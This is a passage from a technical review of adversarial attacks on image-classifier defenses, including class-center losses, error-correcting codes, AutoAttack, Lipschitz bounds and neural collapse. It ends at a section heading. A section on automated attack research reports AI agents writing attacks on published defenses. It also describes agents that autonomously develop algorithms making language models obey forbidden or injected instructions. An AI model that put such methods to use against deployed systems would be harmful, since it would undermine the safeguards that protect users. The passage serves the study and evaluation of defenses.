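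This loss works much better at the start of the attack, when the cross-entropy fails, because its gradient with respect to the feature vector, 2(f − μₜ), is largest when the vector is far from the target center and always points along the line to it. The attack is also guaranteed to succeed once the loss, the squared distance to the target center, falls below 55.6, a quarter of 222, because no other center can then be nearer.

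Pang and colleagues had used essentially the same loss in their targeted attack, which left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. The most likely reason for the gap is that they tried only one target per picture. If attacks toward nine targets each failed on 26.6% of pictures, independently of one another, all nine would fail on about seven pictures in a million. In practice the failures are not independent, because some pictures resist change toward any class, but the calculation shows how much accuracy can remain when an attack tries only one target.

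The untargeted loss of Pang and colleagues can rise without changing the prediction, as the three-class example showed. With ten classes, most directions have this effect, because the ten centers span only nine dimensions while the feature vector usually has hundreds. Movement in any of the other dimensions increases the distance to all ten centers equally. For a picture exactly at its center, the loss also gives the attack no direction to follow.

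Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They warn that with an inconsistent loss, like this one, an attack can fail even if it finds the highest possible value. This makes one of Pang and colleagues' checks less reassuring. They had also run their attacks for 100 and 200 steps and found that accuracy barely changed after 50, which suggests that the attacks had converged. But an attack can converge on a point that is far from the true center and still correctly classified.

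### The coded network's extra functions

The coded networks' accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5 was the warning sign that the original attack had failed, and Tramèr and colleagues found a likely reason in the published code. It applied a chain of functions between the networks' raw outputs and the attacker's loss, and each of these functions can damage the gradient. In the table, z is the vector of raw bit outputs, C_k is the codeword of class k, and y is the true class.

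| Step | Formula | What happens to the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squash each bit | s = tanh(z) | The slope is 0.0002 at z = 5 and rounds to exactly zero above about 9 |
| Score each class | q_k = max(s·C_k, 0) | A class with a negative score contributes nothing |
| Take the logarithm | a_k = ln q_k | The slope is 1/q_k, which is infinite when the score is zero |
| Apply the softmax | p_k = exp(a_k) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ) | A class with a score of zero gets a probability of zero |
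| Take the logarithm again, for the cross-entropy | loss = −ln p_y | The loss is almost flat when p_y is close to 1 |

Mathematically, the third and fourth steps cancel out. Since exp(ln q) = q, the softmax of the logarithms is just each score divided by the sum of the scores, which is the formula in Verma and Swami's paper. The logarithm was probably there because attack software takes logits as input. But the steps don't cancel when a computer calculates the gradient, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps together. Since the codewords are uncorrelated, the wrong classes score close to zero when the network classifies a picture confidently. The computer then multiplies a very large slope by a nearly zero one, and the resulting gradient can be badly rounded or undefined.

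Tramèr and colleagues described the effect as an accidental version of a trick that a dishonest designer could use. Adding a function that does nothing mathematically but ruins the gradient makes any undefended network look robust to gradient attacks. An attacker who knows the design can remove the function.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" broke TanhEns32, a defense based on error-correcting codes. The attack removed the squashing function and the logarithm, so that each class's score became the dot product of the raw bit outputs and the class's codeword. It also replaced the cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. These changes cut TanhEns32's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 57% to under 20%.

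Removing the network's squashing function can change its predictions. Suppose the codewords for two classes are (+1, +1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1), and the raw outputs are 10, −2 and −2. These sum to 6, which favors the first class. After squashing with tanh, the outputs are 1, −0.96 and −0.96, which sum to −0.92 and favor the second. An attacker can still use the altered network to find a direction in which to change an image, but has to test the resulting images on the original network.

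Three more changes brought the accuracy to under 5%. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran each attack from five random starting points, and counted a picture as misclassified if any of the 100 steps in a run produced a wrong answer, even if later steps undid it. The full attack takes up to 4,500 gradient steps per picture. They did not report how much each change contributed, but said that such tricks usually lower accuracy by a few percentage points each.

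Verma and Swami's undefended softmax network had kept 7.0% accuracy under their weaker PGD attack. The coded network's 50-point advantage in the original comparison therefore disappeared almost completely, as did its lead over Mądry's adversarially trained network.

### Flipping the code one bit at a time

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, tried the harder task of making the network give, with high confidence, a wrong answer chosen at random for each picture.

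Zhang and colleagues first adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that raises the target class's logit above all the others. A coded network has no logit per class, so they used each class's correlation with the squashed outputs instead. The attack worked less well than on ordinary networks, and they suspected that the correlations respond too weakly to changes in the image. They also noticed that an attack could change one bit while leaving the others almost unchanged, because the network learns the bits separately. Verma and Swami had intended this independence as a protection, but Zhang and colleagues used it to attack the bits one after another.

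Their loss ignores the decoder and works on the raw bit outputs. If the target class has the codeword (t₁, …, t_N), with each entry +1 or −1, the attacker looks for the change δ to the picture that minimizes

‖δ‖₂ − λ · min(2t₁z₁, …, 2t_N z_N, c)

The product tᵢzᵢ is positive when bit i agrees with the target codeword. Because of the minimum, the attack always works on the bit that disagrees most. The constant c sets how large the product must be for every bit before the attack stops increasing it, and a search over λ balances the attack's success against the size of the change.

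In the earlier four-bit example, the cat picture had squashed outputs of 0.9, −0.8, 0.7 and −0.6, which correspond to raw outputs of 1.47, −1.10, 0.87 and −0.69. The codeword for truck is (+1, −1, −1, +1). The four doubled products are 2.9, 2.2, −1.7 and −1.4, so the attack lowers the third output first. Once the third product is no longer the lowest, the attack raises the fourth output.

Zhang and colleagues built their own coded networks, which gave each bit its own ten-layer branch on top of six shared layers. This separates the bits more than Verma and Swami's design, where each network computed several bits. They used 16-bit codes for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and a 32-bit code for 32 classes of traffic signs. The table shows their strongest setting, on 300 pictures per dataset. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, converted from the signal-to-noise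 ratios they reported.

| Dataset | Bit-level attack, coded network | Adapted Carlini–Wagner, coded network | Carlini–Wagner, one-hot network | Distortion, bit-level attack | Distortion, one-hot network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 92.6% | 100% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Traffic signs | 93.3% | 42.3% | 81.5% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | 72.3% | 57.6% | 78% | 19.5 | 13.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the code forced the attacker to make changes about a fifth larger, a small gain. On traffic signs, the longer code stopped the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack on most pictures, but the bit-level attack still succeeded. The success rates on traffic signs and MNIST probably understate how vulnerable both kinds of network are, because the search failed on some pictures even against the undefended network.

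Verma and Swami had also claimed that their networks were less confident when an attack fooled them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by raising c. With c = 0, the attack stops pushing each bit as soon as that bit agrees with the target, and the network gave the target class an average probability of 0.546. With c = 5, the probability was 0.993, higher than the 0.908 that the network gave the correct class on unaltered pictures. Raising c from 0 to 5 lowered the attack's success rate from 88.0% to 82.7% and made its changes to the pictures about 43% larger. At c = 5, no confidence threshold could separate the altered pictures from real ones. The low confidence in the earlier results came at least partly from attacks that stopped just past the boundary.

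Tramèr and colleagues had left as an exercise for readers whether the network would be more robust if it rejected every input whose bits did not all agree with a codeword. In the test with c = 5 from the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues counted only pictures that reached the full margin, which means that all 16 bits matched the wrong codeword. They found such pictures for 82.7% of the images they attacked, and the stricter rule would have accepted them. The rule would force an attacker to make larger changes, and an attacker limited to small changes might fail more often, but Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed limit per pixel.

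### AutoAttack and a loss that ignores scale

Each of these attacks required someone to study a particular defense. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the test that RobustBench uses, which was designed to work on most defenses without tuning.

Croce and Hein blamed two features of ordinary PGD for many overestimates of robustness. One is the fixed step size, because the best value varies from network to network. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss found so far has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point. The attacker chooses only the number of steps.

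The other is the cross-entropy, whose gradient depends on the scale of the logits. The margin loss avoids vanishing gradients, but its value also changes with scale, and Croce and Hein worried that an extreme scale could still cause trouble. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

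Here z_y is the true class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat picture in the first example, with logits of 3, 2 and −1, the DLR is −(3 − 2)/(3 − (−1)) = −0.25. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes the margin loss from −1 to −100 but leaves the DLR at −0.25. As with the margin loss, a positive value means the classifier is wrong. A targeted version replaces the wrong class with the highest logit with a chosen class.

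On an MMC network, the DLR loss also keeps the attack from being pulled toward nine equally distant wrong-class centers at once. When all the wrong classes have equal logits, its gradient raises the second-highest logit and lowers the third-highest, so the attack moves toward one wrong class.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but one of the 49 cases without randomness, and more than ten points lower in 13 of them. Two of the classifiers that fell furthest belong to the class-center family. One was the larger MMC network, ResNet-110. The other used the prototype conformity loss, which pulls each picture's features toward a learned center for its class and pushes them away from the other classes' centers. Mustafa and colleagues proposed this loss in 2019 and applied it at several layers inside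 the network as well as near the output. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | MMC | Prototype conformity loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.52% | 89.16% |
| Strongest in the original paper | 31.4% | 32.32% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 8.16% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, untargeted | 0.49% | 4.54% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR, nine targets | 0.00% | 1.13% |
| Smallest-change attack, nine targets | 0.00% | 0.71% |
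| Black-box attack | 35.82% | 33.91% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% | 0.28% |

The cross-entropy attack lowered the MMC network's accuracy by only about four percentage points, as expected when the gradient is zero. This casts doubt on the 24% that Tramèr and colleagues started from. That figure probably did not come from cross-entropy, since it is close to the 24.8% that Pang and colleagues had measured on the smaller network with their own losses.

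Of the two changes to the MMC attack, comparing the true center with its nearest rival mattered more than trying every target class. The untargeted DLR attack made only the first change and still reduced accuracy to 0.49%. Trying all nine targets removed the rest. Pang and colleagues had written down the nearest-rival comparison as one of their difference losses, but they never ran PGD on it.

The black-box attack left MMC with 35.82% accuracy, close to what Pang and colleagues had found with their own gradient-free attack on the smaller network. They had taken the agreement between that attack and PGD as evidence of real robustness, but the network attacked here had a true robust accuracy of zero.

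Auto-PGD, using ordinary cross-entropy, cut the accuracy of the prototype conformity loss to 8.16%, so the defense had looked robust mostly because the original attack was too weak. The individual attacks succeeded on different images, which is why combining them worked better than any one alone.

The choice of loss mattered on other networks too. Across 43 models, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy loss, 49.46% with margin loss and 48.53% with DLR loss. On individual models, margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR loss did, and never more than 5 points lower.

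AutoAttack's DLR loss corrects for the scale of the class scores, but it can't restore a gradient that a coded network's squashing function has already reduced to zero. AutoAttack's black-box attack doesn't need gradients, but it did poorly on both class-center networks. Croce and Hein did not test Verma and Swami's coded networks. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

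### Can a machine write the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy had worked on all the defenses, and each attack had needed tuning by hand. AutoAttack, a fixed procedure, was soon a counterexample for MMC, where it did at least as well as the hand-written attack. Their conclusion held up better for other defenses, such as the network that keeps only its largest activations, where other attacks did much better than AutoAttack.

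For several years, people adapted attacks by writing the code themselves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes this as the best way researchers found to break most image defenses, with a human working out the attack and a computer running it far more effectively than any human could by hand. Language models that write and run code made it possible to automate working out the attack as well.

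Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, two of the 2020 paper's four authors, helped build a test of this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the code of 51 published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. For each defense, an agent received a correct way to run it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images. A defense counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its original value.

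The agents had to run the defense as a single function, make that function differentiable, take one FGSM step, and extend it to PGD, in four stages. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. The most common obstacles were ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. No agent worked out how to fix a gradient that pointed in a useless direction.

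The 51 defenses included both MMC and Verma and Swami's codes, and the agents broke neither. None of six agent setups produced a working attack on MMC. The best attack on Verma and Swami's network lowered its accuracy from 89.0% to 62.9%, although a recipe published five years earlier had lowered it to under 5%. In a more general experiment, giving the model the published attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate, which suggests that the missing recipe wasn't the main problem.

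The results improved quickly. In the final version of the same paper, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses and a combination of agents broke 37%. The combination broke 87% of the simplified defenses. These figures are for models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026.

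*Claudini* (2026) describes a loop in which coding agents develop attacks on language models with no human involved. The agents invent an attack algorithm, test it, and add it to a pool that later attempts can build on. They had full access to the target models' weights, as white-box attackers of image classifiers do. Their algorithms beat more than 30 existing methods at making models obey forbidden or injected instructions. The paper presents this as evidence that agents can automate incremental security research, and argues that every new defense should at least have to survive such a search.

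These agents attacked language models, so the result doesn't show that they would break a coded image classifier. But it does contradict the broad claim made in 2020 that a strong attack always needs a person to tune it. The narrower claim that no fixed attack is enough still holds, so a defense with an unusual output layer can pass AutoAttack without being robust.

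## Why well-separated outputs do not make a classifier robust

The attacks of 2020 broke particular networks, so a longer code or better-placed centers might still have held up. But no choice of code or centers can make a classifier robust by itself, because a network can turn a small change in the picture into a large change in its output. The designs rely on the assumption that an attacker who has to move the output a long way must also change the picture a lot.

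### From distant outputs to distant inputs

Verma and Swami wrote the argument out for codes. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every pixel value. A small change δx in the picture changes the logits by about J·δx, so

‖δz‖ ≤ ‖J‖ · ‖δx‖

where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. An attacker who needs to move the logits by ‖δz‖ must change the picture by at least ‖δz‖/‖J‖. Most defenses, they wrote, try to shrink ‖J‖, whereas theirs increases the ‖δz‖ that the attacker needs. This relies on their assumption that ‖J‖ is about the same for softmax and coded networks.

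However, J gives the slopes at only one picture. After an attack changes the picture, the slopes can be much steeper, so similar values of ‖J‖ at the test pictures don't limit how steep the slopes can be between them.

The assumption also can't hold for every code. Suppose a designer writes each codeword of the 16-bit Hadamard code four times to get 64 bits. The Euclidean distance between two codewords with ±1 entries is 2√d, where d is their Hamming distance, so it doubles from 5.7 to 11.3 as d rises from 8 to 32. But if the network computes every copy of a bit in the same way, J contains each row four times and ‖J‖ doubles too, so the attacker needs exactly the same change to the picture as before.

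With class centers, a designer can turn any ordinary softmax classifier into one with perfectly separated outputs and gain no robustness at all. Add one layer that averages the L class centers, weighted by the softmax probabilities:

f = p₁μ₁ + … + p_Lμ_L

If the centers are evenly spread and have length C, the inner product of f with center j is C²(L·pⱼ − 1)/(L − 1). This grows with pⱼ, so the nearest center always belongs to the most probable class. The new classifier therefore gives the same answer as the old one for every picture, and the same adversarial examples fool both. If the designer first multiplies the logits by a large constant, almost every probability becomes nearly 0 or 1, and almost every feature vector lies very close to a center. The MMC loss is then close to zero on almost every correctly classified picture, and the classes are as far apart as the geometry allows. Robust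 accuracy is still the same as the original network's, which is about 0% after normal training.

### A guarantee that does hold

The argument needs a limit on how far the features can move. A network has Lipschitz constant K if, for any two pictures x and x′,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖

Unlike ‖J‖ at one picture, K covers every point an attack might reach.

Take a nearest-center classifier whose centers are all D apart, and a picture whose feature vector is exactly at the right center. After a change δ to the picture, the vector is at most K‖δ‖ from the right center and at least D − K‖δ‖ from every other. The answer cannot change as long as the smaller of these bounds belongs to the right center, which means

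‖δ‖ < D / (2K)

If the vector starts at a distance r from its center, the same steps give (D/2 − r)/K.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, proved the general version. If no change of up to ε in the features alters a classifier's prediction, and the network that computes those features has Lipschitz constant L, then no change of up to ε/L in the input alters the prediction either. They called the theorem "somewhat trivial", and the idea is older than the MMC loss. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) cites a 2018 paper by Tsuzuku and colleagues for a similar condition.

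By the formula, a large distance between centers doesn't guarantee robustness by itself. Multiplying all features and centers by 100 changes no predictions, because the nearest center is still the nearest. D and K both grow by a factor of 100, so the guaranteed radius stays the same. Khan and colleagues describe the reverse effect in their own method, where a tighter limit on the network also shrinks the distances between features, so the guaranteed radius doesn't necessarily grow.

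On CIFAR-10, the 8/255 budget allows changes of Euclidean length up to 1.74. The table gives the largest K for which D/(2K) is at least 1.74, for ten evenly spread centers of different lengths.

| Length of the centers | Distance D between centers | Largest K that covers the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.49 | 0.43 |
| 10 (the MMC setting) | 14.9 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 149 | 43 |

The MMC network was much steeper than that. In Pang and colleagues' own tests, Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled it with image changes of average length 0.17. A feature vector at its class center has to move 7.45 to reach the boundary, so if the images started near their centers, the network stretched those changes by a factor of about 44.

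A K above 4.3 does not prove that a network is vulnerable, because K describes the worst image and the worst direction. An attacker within the pixel budget can also make a change of length 1.74 only by moving every value by the full 8. But without some limit on K, the distance between centers does not guarantee any robustness.

The data also limit what spacing can achieve. Suppose two pictures of different classes are a distance h apart, and training puts each exactly on its center. The network has then stretched h to D, so K is at least D/h. The guaranteed radius is therefore at most h/2, whatever D is. Better spacing can still help if K stays fixed, but optimal placement increases D, and therefore the radius, by only about 5%.

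### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Every network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains that multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound. For a normally trained network, this bound is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is too small to be useful.

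The alternative is to build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the product of the constants is also 1. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches a vector, and an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects, has a factor of 1. Common activation functions such as ReLU also have a constant of 1. One run of the network then gives both an answer and a radius within which no attack can change it. For Euclidean changes, the radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·K, where K is the product of the layers' constants. Training still has to produce large gaps, because small gaps give small radii.

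These networks long remained small because keeping large matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updated the weights directly within the set of orthogonal matrices and replaced convolutions with shifts of the image, which made it possible to train networks with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, at a Euclidean radius of 1, their certified accuracy (the share of pictures labeled correctly with a guarantee) was up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this kind. ImageNet pictures have many more pixels than those in CIFAR-10, so a radius of 1 allows a much smaller change per pixel. Guarantees of this size still fall well short of covering the 8/255 budget.

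Khan and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation and suits class centers. They added random noise to each training picture and penalized the network whenever the features moved more than L times as far as the pixels. They then froze the network and classified by the nearest of ten learned prototype pictures, one per class. On MNIST, this combination kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2, while every network trained without the penalty fell to nearly zero.

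On CIFAR-10, the combined model had the highest accuracy under PGD, but Carlini and Wagner's attack needed the same average change, 0.194, with and without the penalty. Khan and colleagues had set the penalty to keep the features from moving more than 0.032 times as far as the pixels, but they moved 0.081 times as far on average, and 95% of the sampled pairs exceeded the limit. Even 0.081 is a poor guide to what an attack can do, because it is an average over random directions, and an attacker looks for the direction that moves the features most.

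### Neural collapse

The MMC loss puts the class centers at evenly spread points by design. Ordinary softmax training tends to produce the same arrangement by itself. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets and kept training after the error on the training set had reached zero. They observed four changes, which they called neural collapse:

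- The feature vectors of each class gather at the class average.
- The class averages, measured from their common mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(L − 1) between every pair.
- The weight vectors of the output layer line up with the class averages.
- The network's answer approaches that of a nearest-center classifier.

The cosine is the one Pang and colleagues derived for their optimal centers. The finding weakens the case that softmax training scatters features too thinly for robustness. It can also be used to test whether well-spread centers and compact classes are enough, because if they were, ordinary networks trained for long enough would be robust.

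Papyan and colleagues believed that collapse does help. They ran DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that alters the network's answer, on 100 test pictures for each combination of network and dataset. They divided the length of the change by the length of the picture. Between the point of zero training error and the end of training, this ratio rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452, so a few combinations improved far more than the rest. This is a gain on that measure, but the test used one fast attack and compared each network only with an earlier version of itself.

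In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, until the training features had collapsed, and then perturbed the training images. Random noise with standard deviation 8/255 barely disturbed the arrangement of the features, but ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 destroyed it and reduced accuracy to 0%.

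When Su and colleagues grouped the altered pictures by the wrong answer the network gave, each group lay in nearly the same direction as the clean average of that wrong class. A change too small to see had moved the features from one tight, well-separated cluster to the neighborhood of another, which they called "cluster leaping". When they aimed each class at the next one in the list, every attack succeeded.

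They also found evidence that the stretching builds up from layer to layer. A nearest-center classifier that used features from the early layers still labeled about 40% of the altered pictures correctly. The attack had targeted the full network, so this result doesn't measure the classifier's robustness, but it suggests that the early layers keep an altered picture close to the original and the later ones move it away.

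*Neural collapse* can accompany robustness. Su and colleagues found that in adversarially trained networks, the features of clean and altered training images clustered at the same evenly spaced points. But TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the predictions on clean and altered images, produced robust networks without collapse. Their features were about ten times less collapsed than those from standard adversarial training, even though both parts of the TRADES loss had fallen close to zero.

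Some researchers still expect collapse to bring robustness. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists adversarial robustness among the benefits of collapse, and *3D-ANC* (2025) uses evenly spaced classes to defend classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds. *Neural Collapse by Design* also argues that ordinary cross-entropy often fails to reach full collapse. If so, the weakness of ordinary networks is not a fair test of whether collapse brings robustness, and networks trained with the paper's own losses, which get much closer to full collapse, might be more robust.

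This argument has some merit. In the bound (D/2 − r)/K, collapse reduces r and, for centers of a given length, makes the smallest D as large as possible. A network with a limited K would gain from both. But Koromilas and colleagues take the claim about adversarial robustness from earlier papers. One of those, by Hein and Andriushchenko, gives a guarantee that divides the gap between scores by the steepest slope nearby, so it also depends on the missing limit on K. In their own experiments, Koromilas and colleagues emphasize a gain on ImageNet-C, a set of pictures with common corruptions such as blur and noise. That agrees with Su and colleagues' results under random noise, but a network can improve on such corruptions without resisting changes chosen to fool it.

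Feature collapse on the training images may not extend to new ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that test features did not collapse in the same way, and that in several settings more collapse in training was associated with worse test results.

### Bounded units, independent bits and dense features

Squashing functions such as tanh, which Verma and Swami expected to make confident errors harder to cause, do not change the predicted class when there is one output per class. The logistic function, for example, is increasing, so the largest logit stays the largest. A softmax classifier and a logistic one with the same logits have the same decision boundaries and the same adversarial examples, and differ only in confidence. With longer codes, squashing can change the predicted class, but it does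 not make the bits harder to flip.

Squashing makes a network look less sensitive than it is. At a logit of 5, the slope of tanh is about 0.00018. Extrapolating from that slope suggests that the logit must fall by about 5,500 before the output reaches zero, but a fall of 5 is enough. An attack that relies on the slope fails for the same reason, even though squashing does not move the decision boundary.

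Error-correcting codes appear to offer more protection, since a code with minimum distance 8 corrects any three wrong bits. If each of 16 bits is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, four or more are wrong in only 0.7% of cases. But this estimate applies to random noise, and an attacker looks for a change that flips many bits at once.

Using separate networks for groups of bits doesn't fully solve this, even if their errors are unrelated. Suppose that flipping any one bit takes a change of length s, and that the logits respond linearly. An attacker can flip m bits at once by adding up the m separate changes. If these are at right angles to each other, the total length is s·√m, so flipping four bits takes a change only twice as long as flipping one. An image with 3,072 values has plenty of room for 16 such directions. If every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.5, flipping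 four bits takes a change 1.26 times as long as flipping one, and if the directions coincide, the change that flips one bit flips all four. The required length would grow faster than √m only if a change that flips one bit tended to push another toward its correct value, and nothing in the code's design makes that happen.

The sample-density argument for the MMC loss has a similar weakness. Density is a count per unit of volume, so it depends on the scale of the features. Halving all the features of a 64-feature network, along with the centers, raises the density by a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, without changing any prediction. Comparing the density with the distance between centers removes this problem, but density still counts neighbors in feature space rather than in pixel space. Two cat pictures with similar features may be far apart in pixels, and a slightly altered picture may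 be far from the original in feature space. The leaping pictures of Su and colleagues ended up near the averages of other classes, where training features are dense.

### When rejection helps

RBF and coded output layers give low confidence to many strange inputs, so a system can refuse to answer them. With class centers, rejecting such inputs doubles the guaranteed radius. Suppose unaltered pictures land within r of their centers, and the classifier rejects any feature vector farther than r from every center. To cause a wrong answer, an attacker must then move the vector at least D − 2r, to within r of a wrong center. The guaranteed radius is therefore (D − 2r)/K, compared with (D/2 − r)/K without rejection. With D = 14.9 and r = 2, guaranteeing robustness to a change of length 1.74 requires a K below 6.3 instead of 3.1.

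Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the factor of two holds for any classifier, if computing time doesn't matter. Take a detector, meaning a classifier that may reject, and suppose that for a given picture it never gives a wrong answer within a distance ε. It can be turned into an ordinary classifier that is right within ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered picture, and use its answer if it gives one.
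2. If it rejects, search all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and use that answer.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's answer is right. Tramèr also proved the converse, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Codes can likewise detect about twice as many errors as they can correct, so a code with d = 8 detects up to seven wrong bits but corrects only three.

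The search is far too slow to run on a real network, but the theorem is useful for checking claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against changes of Euclidean length 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr thought the most likely explanation was that the detectors had been tested against weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner had studied ten earlier detectors and found that many missed adversarial examples even when the attacks weren't designed to evade them.

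Results from methods with mathematical guarantees closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

Rejection is still useful in some cases. The theorem ignores computing time, so a fast detector might achieve robustness that no fast classifier can. Rejection also helps against inputs that nobody designed to fool the system, such as random noise, where the evidence for RBF and coded outputs is good. And it helps when a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, provided that a person or another system handles the rejected cases. An attacker may still be able to force a rejection. Under Tramèr's definition, this is a success for the defense, but it might not be one for a car that has to recognize a stop sign.

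A limit on K can also determine the rejection rule, as in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). For class centers, an attack of length e can move a feature vector at most K·e past the boundary, so a classifier that rejects everything within K·e of the boundary rejects every adversarial example of that size. With K = 2 and e = 1.74, it rejects vectors within 3.5 of the boundary and still accepts pictures near their centers, which are 7.45 from the boundary. With the factor of 44 estimated for the MMC network, it would reject everything within 77 of the boundary, including those pictures.

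## 2020 to 2025: coded outputs with independent networks and adversarial training

The coded networks that Tramèr and colleagues broke had two weaknesses that a better design might remove. Some columns of the code defined almost the same task, and groups of bits shared most of their layers, so one small change to an image could flip many bits together. Three groups have since published coded networks that address one or both weaknesses. They report that their best versions reach between 14.5% and 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but much of the spread comes from how hard each group attacked its own network.

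### ECNN: choosing a code for its columns

Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, developed a design much like Verma and Swami's before learning of theirs. Their error-correcting neural network (ECNN) uses 30 binary classifiers for CIFAR-10. They searched for a code matrix with large distances between rows and between columns.

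Hamming distance is a poor measure for columns, because complementary columns differ in every position but set the same task. Song and colleagues therefore used the variation of information, which treats each column as a split of the classes into two groups:

VI(m, n) = H(m) + H(n) − 2·I(m, n)

H is the entropy of a split, and I is the information that one split gives about the other. Two columns that are identical or complementary have a distance of 0, and the maximum distance is 2 bits. Bits 2 and 10 of the 16-bit Hadamard code agree on eight of the ten classes and have a distance of 1.44 bits. Two even splits that agree on six classes have a distance of 1.94 bits. The search minimizes the sum of the inverse squared distances over all pairs of rows and all pairs of columns, so the closest pairs count most.

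Song and colleagues trained all 30 classifiers together. The classifiers share the first eight of nine blocks of ResNet-20, a small standard network. Each has its own ninth block, and all of them share the final linear layer. This takes 490,497 parameters, about a fifth of what TanhEns16 uses. They shared the final layer because classifiers with separate final layers could all learn the same features in a different order, and an attack on one would then carry over to the rest. Song and colleagues proved that a shared layer prevents this in almost every case, provided there are enough classifiers. With ten classes and 32 features per classifier, the proof requires at least 36 classifiers, slightly more than the 30 they used.

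They also wanted each classifier's features to be useless for the other bits. Their original formula feeds one classifier's features into another's final layer and rewards an unsure answer. Once all classifiers share that layer, the formula only rewards each classifier for being a little less sure of its own bit:

loss per bit = cross-entropy − γ · (entropy of the predicted bit)

Song and colleagues note that this term amounts to label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network toward slightly uncertain labels. They still call it a diversity term, although it no longer compares the classifiers with one another.

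They tested variants on CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 0.04.

| ECNN variant | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 classifiers, full design | 85.1% | 71.6% |
| 30 classifiers, 15 columns plus their complements | 84.0% | 31.1% |
| 30 classifiers, no shared layers | 79.2% | 51.1% |
| 25 classifiers | 85.5% | 48.5% |
| 10 classifiers | 84.6% | 41.2% |
| 10 classifiers, no diversity term | not reported | 17.0% |

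Duplicating half the tasks lowered accuracy by 40 points even though the codewords stayed far apart, which fits Dietterich and Bakiri's old warning about correlated columns. The jump from 48.5% to 71.6% between 25 and 30 classifiers is harder to explain, because accuracy hardly changed between 15 and 25. The code matrix may have happened to be better, or the attack may have happened to fail on the largest network.

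### What the attack on ECNN missed

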